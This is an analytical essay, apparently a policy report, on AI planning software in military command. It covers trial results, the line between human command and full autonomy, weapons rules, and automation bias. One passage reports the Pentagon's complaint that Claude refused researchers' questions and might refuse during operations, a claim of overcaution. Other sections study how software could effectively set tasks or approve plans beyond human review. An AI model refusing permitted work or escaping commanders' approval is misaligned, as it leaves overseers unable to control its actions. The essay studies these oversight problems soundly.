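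Errors can accumulate when the programs are joined together. If each of three programs is right 97 percent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the final plan is right about 91 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, it is right about 73 percent of the time. Over all 13 steps, even 97 percent at every step would leave about a third of the plans with an error somewhere. Errors can accumulate in the same way for human staffs, but they can notice at step nine that someone made a mistake at step two. A chain of programs can do this only if its designers include a way for later programs to check the output of earlier ones.

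Henley gives no validity rate for the combined system. The main figure comes from Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, who said a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and the tool let them finish five or six in the same time. His team had also had a week's practice by then. The official who ran the trial for the laboratory reported a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of the plans during the second week but gave no figure.

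The participants in MASH used the software and also evaluated it as experts. They looked for faults in its reasoning and reported them to the programmers sitting behind them, who could make changes quickly. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but it makes the trial harder to use as a measurement, because the software, the users' skill and perhaps their standards all changed during the two weeks.

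In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek*, an article in the Turkish business newspaper Ekonomim, reports that about 100 people were at MASH. That figure would include people other than the crews whose performance the Air Force measured, so it is not the sample size.

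The Air Force held another DASH trial in July 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes tools that recommended actions against targets and quickly generated courses of action. A Space Force officer led the crew, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. The organisers collected data on the crew's workload, and one of them said that a well-designed combination of people and software can free an operator's attention. ExecutiveGov gives no figures for workload, speed or validity. A lower workload would help, since a tired officer is more likely to overlook the cloud, but it could also mean the crew was checking less.

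### Thunderforge

While DASH deals with decisions that crews make in minutes, Thunderforge is aimed at the slower planning that large headquarters do. The project is run by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, and has involved the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Scale AI, one of the companies promoting the project's results, sells AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal) for military planning.

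In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement on the Defense One website, Scale AI claims that its agents can shorten planning time by 36 percent and offers an electronic book with results from Thunderforge. Because the claim comes from the vendor, it should carry much less weight than a result from the Defense Innovation Unit or either command would. Scale AI does not explain in the advertisement which plans it timed, what it compared them with, or whether the faster plans were any good.

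A saving of 36 percent is plausible and could be consistent with the much larger gains in the Air Force's trials. Henley reports that the software in DASH 3 was up to 90 percent faster at generating plans. Suppose that a headquarters spends 40 percent of its planning time generating and comparing plans, and the rest on meetings, approvals and coordination with allies. Cutting that 40 percent by nine-tenths would save 36 percent of the total, so a ten-day planning process would take 6.4 days. These proportions are invented, but they illustrate why a very fast planner may produce only a moderate saving. To save much more, the headquarters would have to shorten its meetings, and the staff comes to understand the plan in some of them.

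### From a valid plan to a successful one

Speed, the number of options, the validity of plans and success against an enemy are separate measurements, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another. Faster planning may help very little if most of the time is spent flying to the target. If the flight takes two hours, cutting planning from 19 minutes to one shortens the operation by about 13 percent. The same saving would matter more to a crew with an incoming missile on the radar, which would have far less than 18 minutes to respond.

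The difference between a valid plan and a successful one is harder to see. A plan is valid if the force could carry it out and it makes tactical sense to an expert. Suppose the software proposes sending a convoy through the northern channel at dawn, escorted by three frigates. The ships have enough fuel, the helicopters have enough range and the channel is clear of mines, so a grader approves the plan. But the last four convoys also sailed at dawn, and the enemy has moved its launchers to the headland overnight, so the convoy loses two tankers even though the plan was valid. A plan to send the tankers through at midnight without an escort might fail the grader's test but succeed because the enemy is watching the frigates.

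DASH 3 can't show how often this would happen. Assume that invalid plans always fail. A plan's chance of success is then its chance of being valid multiplied by the chance that a valid plan succeeds. If the staff's valid plans work 80 percent of the time, its plans succeed 0.48 × 0.8 = 38 percent of the time overall. If the enemy has learned to predict the software, and the software's valid plans work only 40 percent of the time, its plans succeed 0.97 × 0.4 = 39 percent of the time, about as often as the staff's, despite being valid more often. The reverse is just as possible, because the software's unfamiliar plans might surprise the enemy more often than the staff's do, as Clark and colleagues hope.

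| Test | Speed | Number of options | Validity of plans | Success against a thinking enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSBA wargames | Shorter, steadier planning times | More possible kill chains and simultaneous actions | Not graded separately | Not tested, because the enemy was scripted |
| DASH 1 | Decisions in a seventh of the time | Three times as many valid solutions | Errors "on par" with people | No result reported |
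| DASH 2 | Under ten seconds | 30 times as many | "On par" with people, though some plans would not work | No result reported |
| DASH 3 | Under a minute, against about 19 | More than people, with no figure | 97 percent for the best system, 48 for people | No result reported |
| MASH | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one captain's account | "Remarkable increase", with no figure | No figure | No result reported |
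| DASH, July 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure | No result reported |
| Thunderforge | 36 percent less time, by the vendor's claim | No figure | No figure | No result reported |

The last column matters most for decision-centric warfare, since the theory is about making the enemy decide badly. Testing the theory would take a live opponent who wants to win, has time to study the software's habits, and preferably has planning software too. The organisers could then measure how long the opponent took to decide and how often it misjudged what the other side was doing. To find out whether the software made the difference, they would also need to repeat the contest with the same forces and a human staff. Such experiments are expensive, but a navy could start with two officers playing a few dozen games on a map of one strait, with neither told whether a person or a program is planning for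 the other side.

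## Where the model differs from full autonomy

In the wargames and the Air Force trials, people gave the software problems to solve and decided what to do with its plans. The jobs assigned to the software distinguish this arrangement from full autonomy, regardless of how advanced the software is or how many weapons it can direct.

### Who does each job

Every operation involves four functions: setting the task, building a plan, approving the plan and carrying it out. Carrying out the plan includes both directing the units and fighting.

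| Arrangement | Sets the task | Builds the plan | Approves the plan | Directs the units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual command | Commander | Staff | Commander | Staff |
| Decision support | Commander | Staff, using the software's information or suggestions | Commander | Staff |
| Human command with machine control | Commander | Software | Commander | Staff at first, software later |
| Full autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software |

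Decision support and machine control, the second and third rows, overlap. A decision support system that drafts entire plans does the same work as a machine control system in its first stage, when staff still send the orders. Machine control differs more sharply from full autonomy, the fourth row, in which the commander no longer sets the task or approves the plan.

Clark and colleagues make the same distinction. They want "narrow" artificial intelligence, built for a particular job such as predicting how a plan will turn out, rather than "general AI". Their example of general AI is a control system that decides what tasks need doing, writes its own task orders and approves the plan.

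The label is misleading because a very simple program could do all three. A navy could write one that creates a task to sink any boat within five miles of a convoy and then approves whichever plan scores highest. This program would not be generally intelligent, but it would make the admiral's decisions. A far more capable model that only drafted plans would leave those decisions to the admiral. Software therefore takes over the decisions only when someone gives it the authority, although people may be more tempted to do so as its plans improve.

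### Loops and weapons

Debates about military autonomy more often use labels that describe a person's part in firing a weapon. An operator is "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only targets the operator has selected, and "on the loop" if the weapon selects targets itself while the operator watches and can stop it. People are "out of the loop" if the weapon selects and attacks targets with no one supervising.

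The Pentagon's formal terms are similar. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, which Gubrud (2015) examines, covers any weapon that can pick and attack targets by itself once someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons include some "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target without further guidance, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

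Weapons don't always fit one label. WJLTA (2021), a law journal, cites Israel's Harpy, which usually has set objectives before launch but can circle for up to two and a half hours. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many existing weapons meet several of the Pentagon's definitions, depending on their operating mode.

The labels fit human command with machine control even less well, because it contains more than one loop. An admiral who approves a plan is in the loop for planning, but on the loop while the software directs the ships. If the plan uses a drone that picks its own targets, the admiral may be out of the loop when it fires. The admiral can hold all three positions in one afternoon, so a promise to keep a human in the loop means little until someone specifies which decision it covers.

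Who sets the task and who selects the target are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible.

| | Marines select the targets | A weapon selects the targets |
|---|---|---|
| **The admiral sets the task** | The admiral orders marines to destroy the launchers on the headland | The admiral sends armed drones to destroy any launcher they find on the headland |
| **Software sets the task** | Software decides that the launchers must go and orders marines to attack them | Software decides that the launchers must go and sends the drones |

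When the admiral sends the drones, the operation remains under human command even though it uses an autonomous weapon. If software sends the marines instead, the operation uses no autonomous weapon and a person chooses every shot, but no person has decided that the attack is worth the marines' lives or that the country should start fighting ashore. A ban on autonomous weapons would prevent the first operation but permit the second.

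### Hard cases

The boundary is easy to apply when software sends out the orders for a plan the commander has approved. The machine has taken over only the directing of units, as Clark and colleagues intend for later versions. If the software then changes those orders without the commander's consent, it has also taken over part of the approval.

Clark and colleagues intend a unit that loses its link to carry on alone, and this case is harder to classify. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft loses contact while searching for the missing aircrew. If it flies around a storm and keeps searching, it has built and approved a small change of plan, but it is still doing the task the admiral set. If it instead abandons the search to track a launcher it finds preparing to fire, it has set its own task, so all four functions have moved to the machine, at least until the link returns.

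A frigate captain who made the same choice would be exercising authority that the admiral had delegated under mission command. A crewed ship can therefore stay under human command after losing all contact, but an uncrewed aircraft may not. The admiral can reduce this difference by deciding beforehand what the aircraft should do if it finds a launcher. For situations that nobody foresaw, the admiral can choose a general fallback, such as finishing the search or returning to the ship, so that a person has chosen what the aircraft does even when that choice turns out to be wrong.

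A broad task can shift decisions from the commander to the software even when communications work. If the admiral enters "keep the strait open", the software might divide this into clearing the northern channel, escorting tankers and bombing launchers beside a fishing village. Flying to a certain point needs no separate human decision, but bombing beside a village does, because the admiral made no judgement about the villagers' lives when giving the order.

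If the admiral reads and approves the list of tasks, the bombing becomes the admiral's decision too. If the screen shows only an 82 percent chance of keeping the strait open, the software has set a task that nobody reviewed. Clark and colleagues' design offers some protection because each plan lists the units, tactics and movements for every task. A navy could also require a person to review any subtask that involves force, a border crossing or danger to a crew, unless the original order mentioned it.

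This case also shows a problem with modeling task orders on mission command. The more an admiral leaves open in an order, the more the software decides what the actual tasks are.

Approval by default transfers a different function, the approval of plans, to the software. If the software displays a plan and carries it out after one minute unless the admiral objects, the admiral has only a veto. When a plan takes two minutes to read, the admiral must reject it or let it proceed without having read all of it. Such a countdown would depart from Clark and colleagues' design, in which orders go out only after the commander has selected a plan. A commander who clicks "approve" on every plan without reading it gives the software much the same power, even though the formal procedure is unchanged.

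Giving permission in advance also saves time, but unlike a countdown, it requires a commander to make a decision. An admiral who lets frigates fire on any missile approaching the convoy has considered that situation and accepted the risk. With a countdown, the system acts unless the admiral objects, and the admiral may fail to object because a screen has frozen. A sensible navy would use advance permission for a few urgent cases and require explicit approval for everything else.

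### What the rules cover

Most existing and proposed rules concern weapons, so they have little to say about who sets the tasks or writes the plans.

| Rule or proposal | Status in late November 2026 | Does it reach planning software? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Issued in January 2023, with an update ordered in 2026 | Not unless the software is part of a weapon system |
| Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets | Guidance in a 2021 memo | Yes, but only as guidance |
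| U.S. Senate committee's defence bill | Draft approved by the committee in June 2026 | Possibly, where the software affects the use of force |
| UN talks | Two years to develop an instrument, which may not be binding | No, the subject is weapons |
| Red Cross position | A call for a binding treaty | No, the subject is weapons |

The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designers to make sure that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. An armed drone that had lost its link to its operator would therefore have to stop.

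Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming attacks are also exempt, as long as they target objects and not people. The directive does not ban any type of weapon, although Lawfare describes a widespread belief inside and outside the Pentagon that it does.

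The Pentagon has not clearly defined "appropriate". The 2023 update kept the wording on human judgement, which had been central to the American position at the United Nations (CNAS, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the update a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. A flexible standard has some use because the right amount of judgement for shooting down a missile differs from the right amount for bombing a village. But it also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a particular weapon fails to meet the standard.

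The directive excludes unarmed vehicles and aircraft, and systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover the aircraft searching for the crew or software that only proposes plans. The exclusion becomes less clear when software sends attack orders straight to weapons. If the admiral approves a strike on one particular launcher, a person has selected the target. But if the admiral approves "suppress launchers on the north coast" and the software later picks a launcher and fires a missile at it, no operator has selected that target. Together, the planner and the missile would then fit the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, even if neither would alone. On that reading, the combination would need senior review, though the Pentagon might read its own policy differently.

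The directive's text may also have changed. Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies in June 2026 to adopt artificial intelligence faster. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes a White House memorandum that ordered a review and update of the directive within 90 days. Tan wrote in July, so the deadline had passed by late October, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

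Planning software falls under the Pentagon's six Responsible AI tenets, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, said the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of officials from 10 projects, including tools for tactical decisions. Four of the officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the product after its release. The sample was small, at 10 of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

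Congress may go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and explain what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. For planning software, these records would let investigators check whether a person or the program first proposed an attack. The draft would also forbid using artificial intelligence to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but not to choose nuclear targets.

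International rules are less advanced. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. A review conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, with an agreement to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

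An earlier draft came closer to covering the software that helps plan attacks, because it would have required a person to check military targets identified by artificial intelligence before a strike. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, citing the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian delegates had this requirement removed in September. The account comes from three unnamed people familiar with closed meetings. The requirement would have applied only to targets, so software could still have set tasks that involved no strike.

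The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. In a statement reported by A News, it regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, a step 163 states had urged in a UN committee vote the month before. Such a treaty would forbid some of the weapons in a machine-made plan, but it would not require a person to make or approve the plan.

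### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit how an armed force uses its software. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed with the Pentagon over such limits in early 2026. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* explains that the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on March 3, which allows the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of defence contracts.

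"Fully autonomous weapons" normally means weapons that select and attack targets without a person, so Anthropic's objection would not obviously rule out planning software. Glavcom, citing the Washington Post, reported that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If people then approved each strike, this was decision support regardless of its speed.

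The Pentagon's argument bears more directly on machine control. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the government's evidence to the court. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations.

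A model that refuses to draft a plan can leave the commander without one, even though it has not set a task or approved anything. Human staff can refuse too, and an armed force should want them to refuse a plainly unlawful order. But an admiral can question an officer and quickly find another, while replacing the planning software during a battle could take far longer. A fleet that relies on one supplier's model therefore needs a second model or staff practised at planning without one, whichever side is right about the contract.

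Two courts have reached opposite results, partly because they applied different laws. On August 27, a federal court in California permanently blocked a designation made under a law that covers sabotage by an "adversary". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also found unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking publicly about government use of its models.

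On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. It relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person", and decided that the government did not have to show hostile intent. The dissenting judge disagreed. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after delivery, but the majority found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and saw no connection with its public advocacy. The two courts worked from the same record but applied different laws and disagreed about the government's motive.

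Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. The government opposed it on November 18, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then, and the designation it had upheld remained in force.

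## Whether commanders can judge what the machine proposes

Under human command with machine control, a person approves the machine's plans, but approval is only a decision if that person could have refused for a good reason. To turn down a bad plan, an admiral needs time to read it, enough understanding to see what is wrong with it, and an alternative. The objection to the model is that software working at machine speed and volume removes all three, leaving the admiral with the authority to command but no practical way to use it.

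The admiral needs all three, so the objection succeeds if even one is missing. But each is a matter of degree and depends partly on how a navy sets up the software and how many people it assigns to check the results.

### Time to read the plans

Two of the systems in the Air Force's DASH 2 trial each produced about 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each solution, hardly enough time to read the unit names, would need 50 minutes to review the solutions to one problem and 16 hours and 40 minutes to review all 6,000. In that time, one of the systems could produce about 100,000 more.

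More reviewers would help only up to a point. Seventeen people spending ten seconds on each item could review an hour's output in an hour, but a more serious review of two minutes per item would take 200 people. The objection therefore holds for anyone who tries to read everything.

A crew doesn't have to read every plan the machine proposes. If the machine proposes 300 plans for each of 20 problems and the crew has an hour, it has three minutes per problem, enough to read three plans at a minute each. Human staffs also often offer a commander about three plans, but a staff usually knows what else it considered and dropped, while the crew knows nothing about the other 297.

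### What the filter leaves out

Some filters remove only plans that cannot work, such as one that relies on a missile that cannot reach its target. The commander does not need to see these. Other filters depend on a judgement about what is worth risking. Suppose the software discards any plan with more than a 5 percent chance of losing a ship. One of the discarded plans would send the minehunters in at night, with a 6 percent chance of losing one, and open the strait a week earlier. The admiral might have accepted that risk, but never sees the plan.

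The commentary in War on the Rocks distinguishes this problem, which it calls a "triage trap", from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one by giving the recommendation too much weight. In a triage trap, the software shows the commander only one "best" target. Teaching commanders to be sceptical helps with automation bias but does little about the triage trap, because they cannot compare the recommendation with alternatives they have not seen.

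If a crew has time to read only three plans, ranking a plan fourth has the same effect as deleting it. A navy can reduce the problem by letting the commander set the risk limit and by showing the best plan that each limit excluded.

It can also check the discarded plans afterwards. If 2 percent of them were better than the plan the commander approved, a random sample of 50 would have about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of these, and a sample of 150 about a 95 percent chance. Reading 150 plans at two minutes each takes five hours, which is impossible during a raid but easy for a staff the following week.

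### How people respond to a machine's advice

People can trust a machine too much or too little, and both errors have killed people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Both happened partly because the Patriot missile's automatic tracking and identification failed, and partly because crews routinely relied on the automatic settings. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because a machine gave it, is called algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

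Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with some features hidden. After most answers, they received advice that they were told came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

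People with the least background in artificial intelligence had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm. The chance was 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine. But their measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows how much people relied on the advice, not how often the advice misled them.

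In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point and compared their results with those of 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the algorithm was right. In trials where the algorithm was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and opinions about artificial intelligence.

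Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. The figures for aversion are probably too high, because Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice, and their analysis seems to include many cadets whose first answer was already right. They describe these trials as ones where the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and the algorithm gave advice in four of the nine conditions, so there should be about 524 trials with or without a contradiction, and the analysis includes 516. The same problem would make the rates of automation bias too low, because participants whose wrong first answer matched the algorithm's wrong advice had no reason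 to switch.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. The civilians made almost no distinction between the two. An honest test record might therefore help trained officers decide how closely to check a plan.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to real targeting. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a targeting system. Shereshevsky, a co-author, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information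 closed the gap. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

The comparison shows which source the participants trusted more, but not whether they trusted either one the right amount. Suppose they approved 70 percent of the strikes that officers recommended and 60 percent of those that software recommended, when only half of each deserved approval. They would trust the software less than the officers and still approve too many of its strikes.

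Evidence about attitudes is even less direct. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI. An officer can answer such a survey carefully and still miss a bad plan when tired.

None of this research tested the approval of complete plans. In the aircraft tests, participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, but a commander would see the machine's plan first. Each aircraft also had three features to check, while a plan can fail because of fog, fuel, a broken radio or a neighbour's territorial waters. The tests with cadets could not measure the errors of omission that a bad filter would cause, such as failing to act because the software gave no warning.

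Better software could also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The best system in DASH 3 produced valid plans 97 percent of the time, so about one plan in 33 would be invalid. A reviewer who had just read thirty valid plans might well read the next one quickly.

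The experiments are evidence against the claim that soldiers inevitably defer to machines. But they do not show that a commander can find the flaw in a plan, and the CSBA wargames give some reason to doubt it, because players accepted most proposals with little analysis.

### The Israeli targeting systems

The best-known reports of officers approving a machine's recommendations with little thought come from Gaza. In 2024, the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described a system called Lavender that rated how likely individuals were to be militants. According to *AI at War*, the Canadian think tank CIGI's summary of the investigation, Lavender identified about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. Officers often approved a target in under 20 seconds, despite a reported error rate of 10 percent.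 If that rate applied to the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, also think the claim that decisions took seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

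Others have defended the systems by pointing to the commander's authority. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, quotes the legal scholar Tal Mimran on Gospel, another Israeli system. He describes it as a decision-support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* likewise says that in the Israeli military only a commander can make the final decision to use force. But commanders who are free to disregard recommendations may still have no way of telling which ones are wrong.

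If officers did spend only 20 seconds on each name, the length of the list does not fully explain why. At 20 minutes per name, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 12,300 hours, or about a month for 50 officers working eight hours a day. An army at war might decide that it could not spare the officers or the time, but that would be a human choice about priorities.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, someone made the most important decision before any officer looked at a name, by choosing how confident the system had to be. If software marks everyone who scores above 90, a commander who lowers the threshold to 80 could add thousands of names. An officer who later spends 20 minutes on one of them may check the intelligence carefully, but has no say over the threshold.

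The conflicting accounts also make it hard to apply *Black Box Warfare* to an actual war. People who distrust a machine in an experiment may approve its recommendations when they face a long queue, hate the enemy or have orders to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues warn that if standard procedures require staff to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the result could be as harmful as automation bias, even if no individual officer is biased.

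### A veto with no alternative

A commander who finds a fault in a plan still needs another plan. In the CSBA wargames, players could not write their own because Clark and colleagues wanted to keep them from falling back on habit. This restriction makes sense in an experiment about unfamiliar plans, since players who were free to choose might never have tried one.

Under the rule, a commander in a real operation could understand what was wrong with a plan and still be unable to correct it directly. Suppose the software has no data on fog, and the admiral rejects a plan because the helicopter crews will not be able to see. The next three plans will ignore the fog too. The admiral can keep changing the task order until the software happens to leave the helicopters out, approve a plan that will probably fail, or do nothing while the boats approach.

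Allowing commanders to edit plans would solve this case. For harder cases, a small staff could keep a simple plan ready, such as turning the convoy back to port. That plan might be much worse than a good machine plan, but the admiral would have something to fall back on after refusing a bad one.

The "figure of merit" that players relied on to choose between plans also made it harder for them to refuse a plan. The number had no units, so a player who saw scores of 78 and 74 could not tell whether the difference meant losing another ship or almost nothing.

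A score also changes what an officer has to justify. Nobody will ask why an admiral chose the plan scored 78, but an investigator will certainly ask about choosing the one scored 74 if a tanker sinks. A cautious officer may therefore follow a doubtful score out of self-protection, which looks like automation bias. The software could withhold the scores until the commander has made a provisional choice. This would at least restore the order used in the aircraft tests, where people had to form their own view before they received advice.

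Sometimes the best alternative is not to attack. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits armed forces to attack lawful targets but does not require them to. Armies have often held back, partly because they could not find or strike every target. In his example, a human process finds 100 targets in a year, while a system finds 50 in a day. Even if every recommendation were accurate and lawful, the destruction could be far greater than before.

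Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would show more restraint without the software. The argument does apply to a weakness in any screen where a commander chooses which of three attacks to approve. All three options are based on the assumption that an attack is worthwhile, so one of the three should instead be to wait.

### Explanations, limits and practice

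Players in the CSBA games asked for explanations of communications, movements and each unit's contribution. These would be useful because a commander can check them against sources other than the software. For example, a signals officer can say whether the link to a relay drone will last long enough for the plan, and a navigator may notice that the route passes a headland with enemy launchers.

A screen could accurately show an admiral where every ship will go without explaining why the software estimates that the plan has an 82 percent chance of working. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning predictions are hard to trace back to the data behind them.

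*Black Box Warfare* gives the best evidence that explanations affect people's decisions. Its abstract says explanations reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But getting people to approve more recommendations is an improvement only if the additional approvals are right. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about artificial intelligence. The most effective designs prompt users to verify the answer. A warning such as "This plan fails if the relay drone loses contact before two o'clock" is therefore more useful than a paragraph praising the plan's flexibility.

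Limiting simultaneous tasks would protect the time commanders need for these checks. If a commander needs 12 minutes to compare three plans properly, one person can handle at most five tasks an hour. A navy would have to time its own officers to know where to set the limit. The limit would slow decisions. Dividing the tasks among several commanders would recover some of the lost speed, but they would have to coordinate with one another.

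Requiring the three plans to differ is also sensible, though it is supported by long-standing staff practice and not by trials of the software. The rule would have to define "differ" carefully, because software could otherwise satisfy it by swapping two identical drones. A navy might require each plan to use a different route or main weapon. The third plan may then be much worse than the first, but the admiral could see from it how much would be lost by refusing the first.

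Some evidence suggests that training may help people reject a machine's wrong advice. Cadets followed such advice less often than civilians, but they had also been selected for West Point, and they took the test three years later, when more people had used artificial intelligence. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training made the difference. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest that a short introductory course could backfire by moving people from the least experienced group into the one that relied on the machine most.

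Practice at finding faults in plans would probably help officers more than general lessons about artificial intelligence. If the software is right 97 percent of the time, an officer who reviews ten plans per exercise will see an invalid one about once every three exercises, which is too rare to learn from. Instructors could insert plans with known faults and record how many the officer catches.

The same method would make audits more informative. Suppose an officer reviews 100 plans, three of which are invalid, and approves 97. The officer may have caught all three invalid plans, or may have rejected three valid ones and approved every invalid one. Because the approval rate is the same in both cases, auditors need plans with known faults to tell whether the review is working.

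### When the human plans are worse

One reply to the objection is that human plans are often bad too. In DASH 3, the Air Force judged only 48 percent of the human planners' plans valid, though it had put the planners under unusual pressure. Commanders may get better results from software plans they cannot check perfectly than from staff plans they review carefully.

The table shows what percentage of approved plans would be invalid, based on the two DASH 3 figures and the assumption that the reviewer never rejects a valid plan.

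| Invalid plans the reviewer catches | Invalid among approved staff plans | Invalid among approved software plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 percent | 3 percent |
| Half | 35 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Nine in ten | 10 percent | 0.3 percent |

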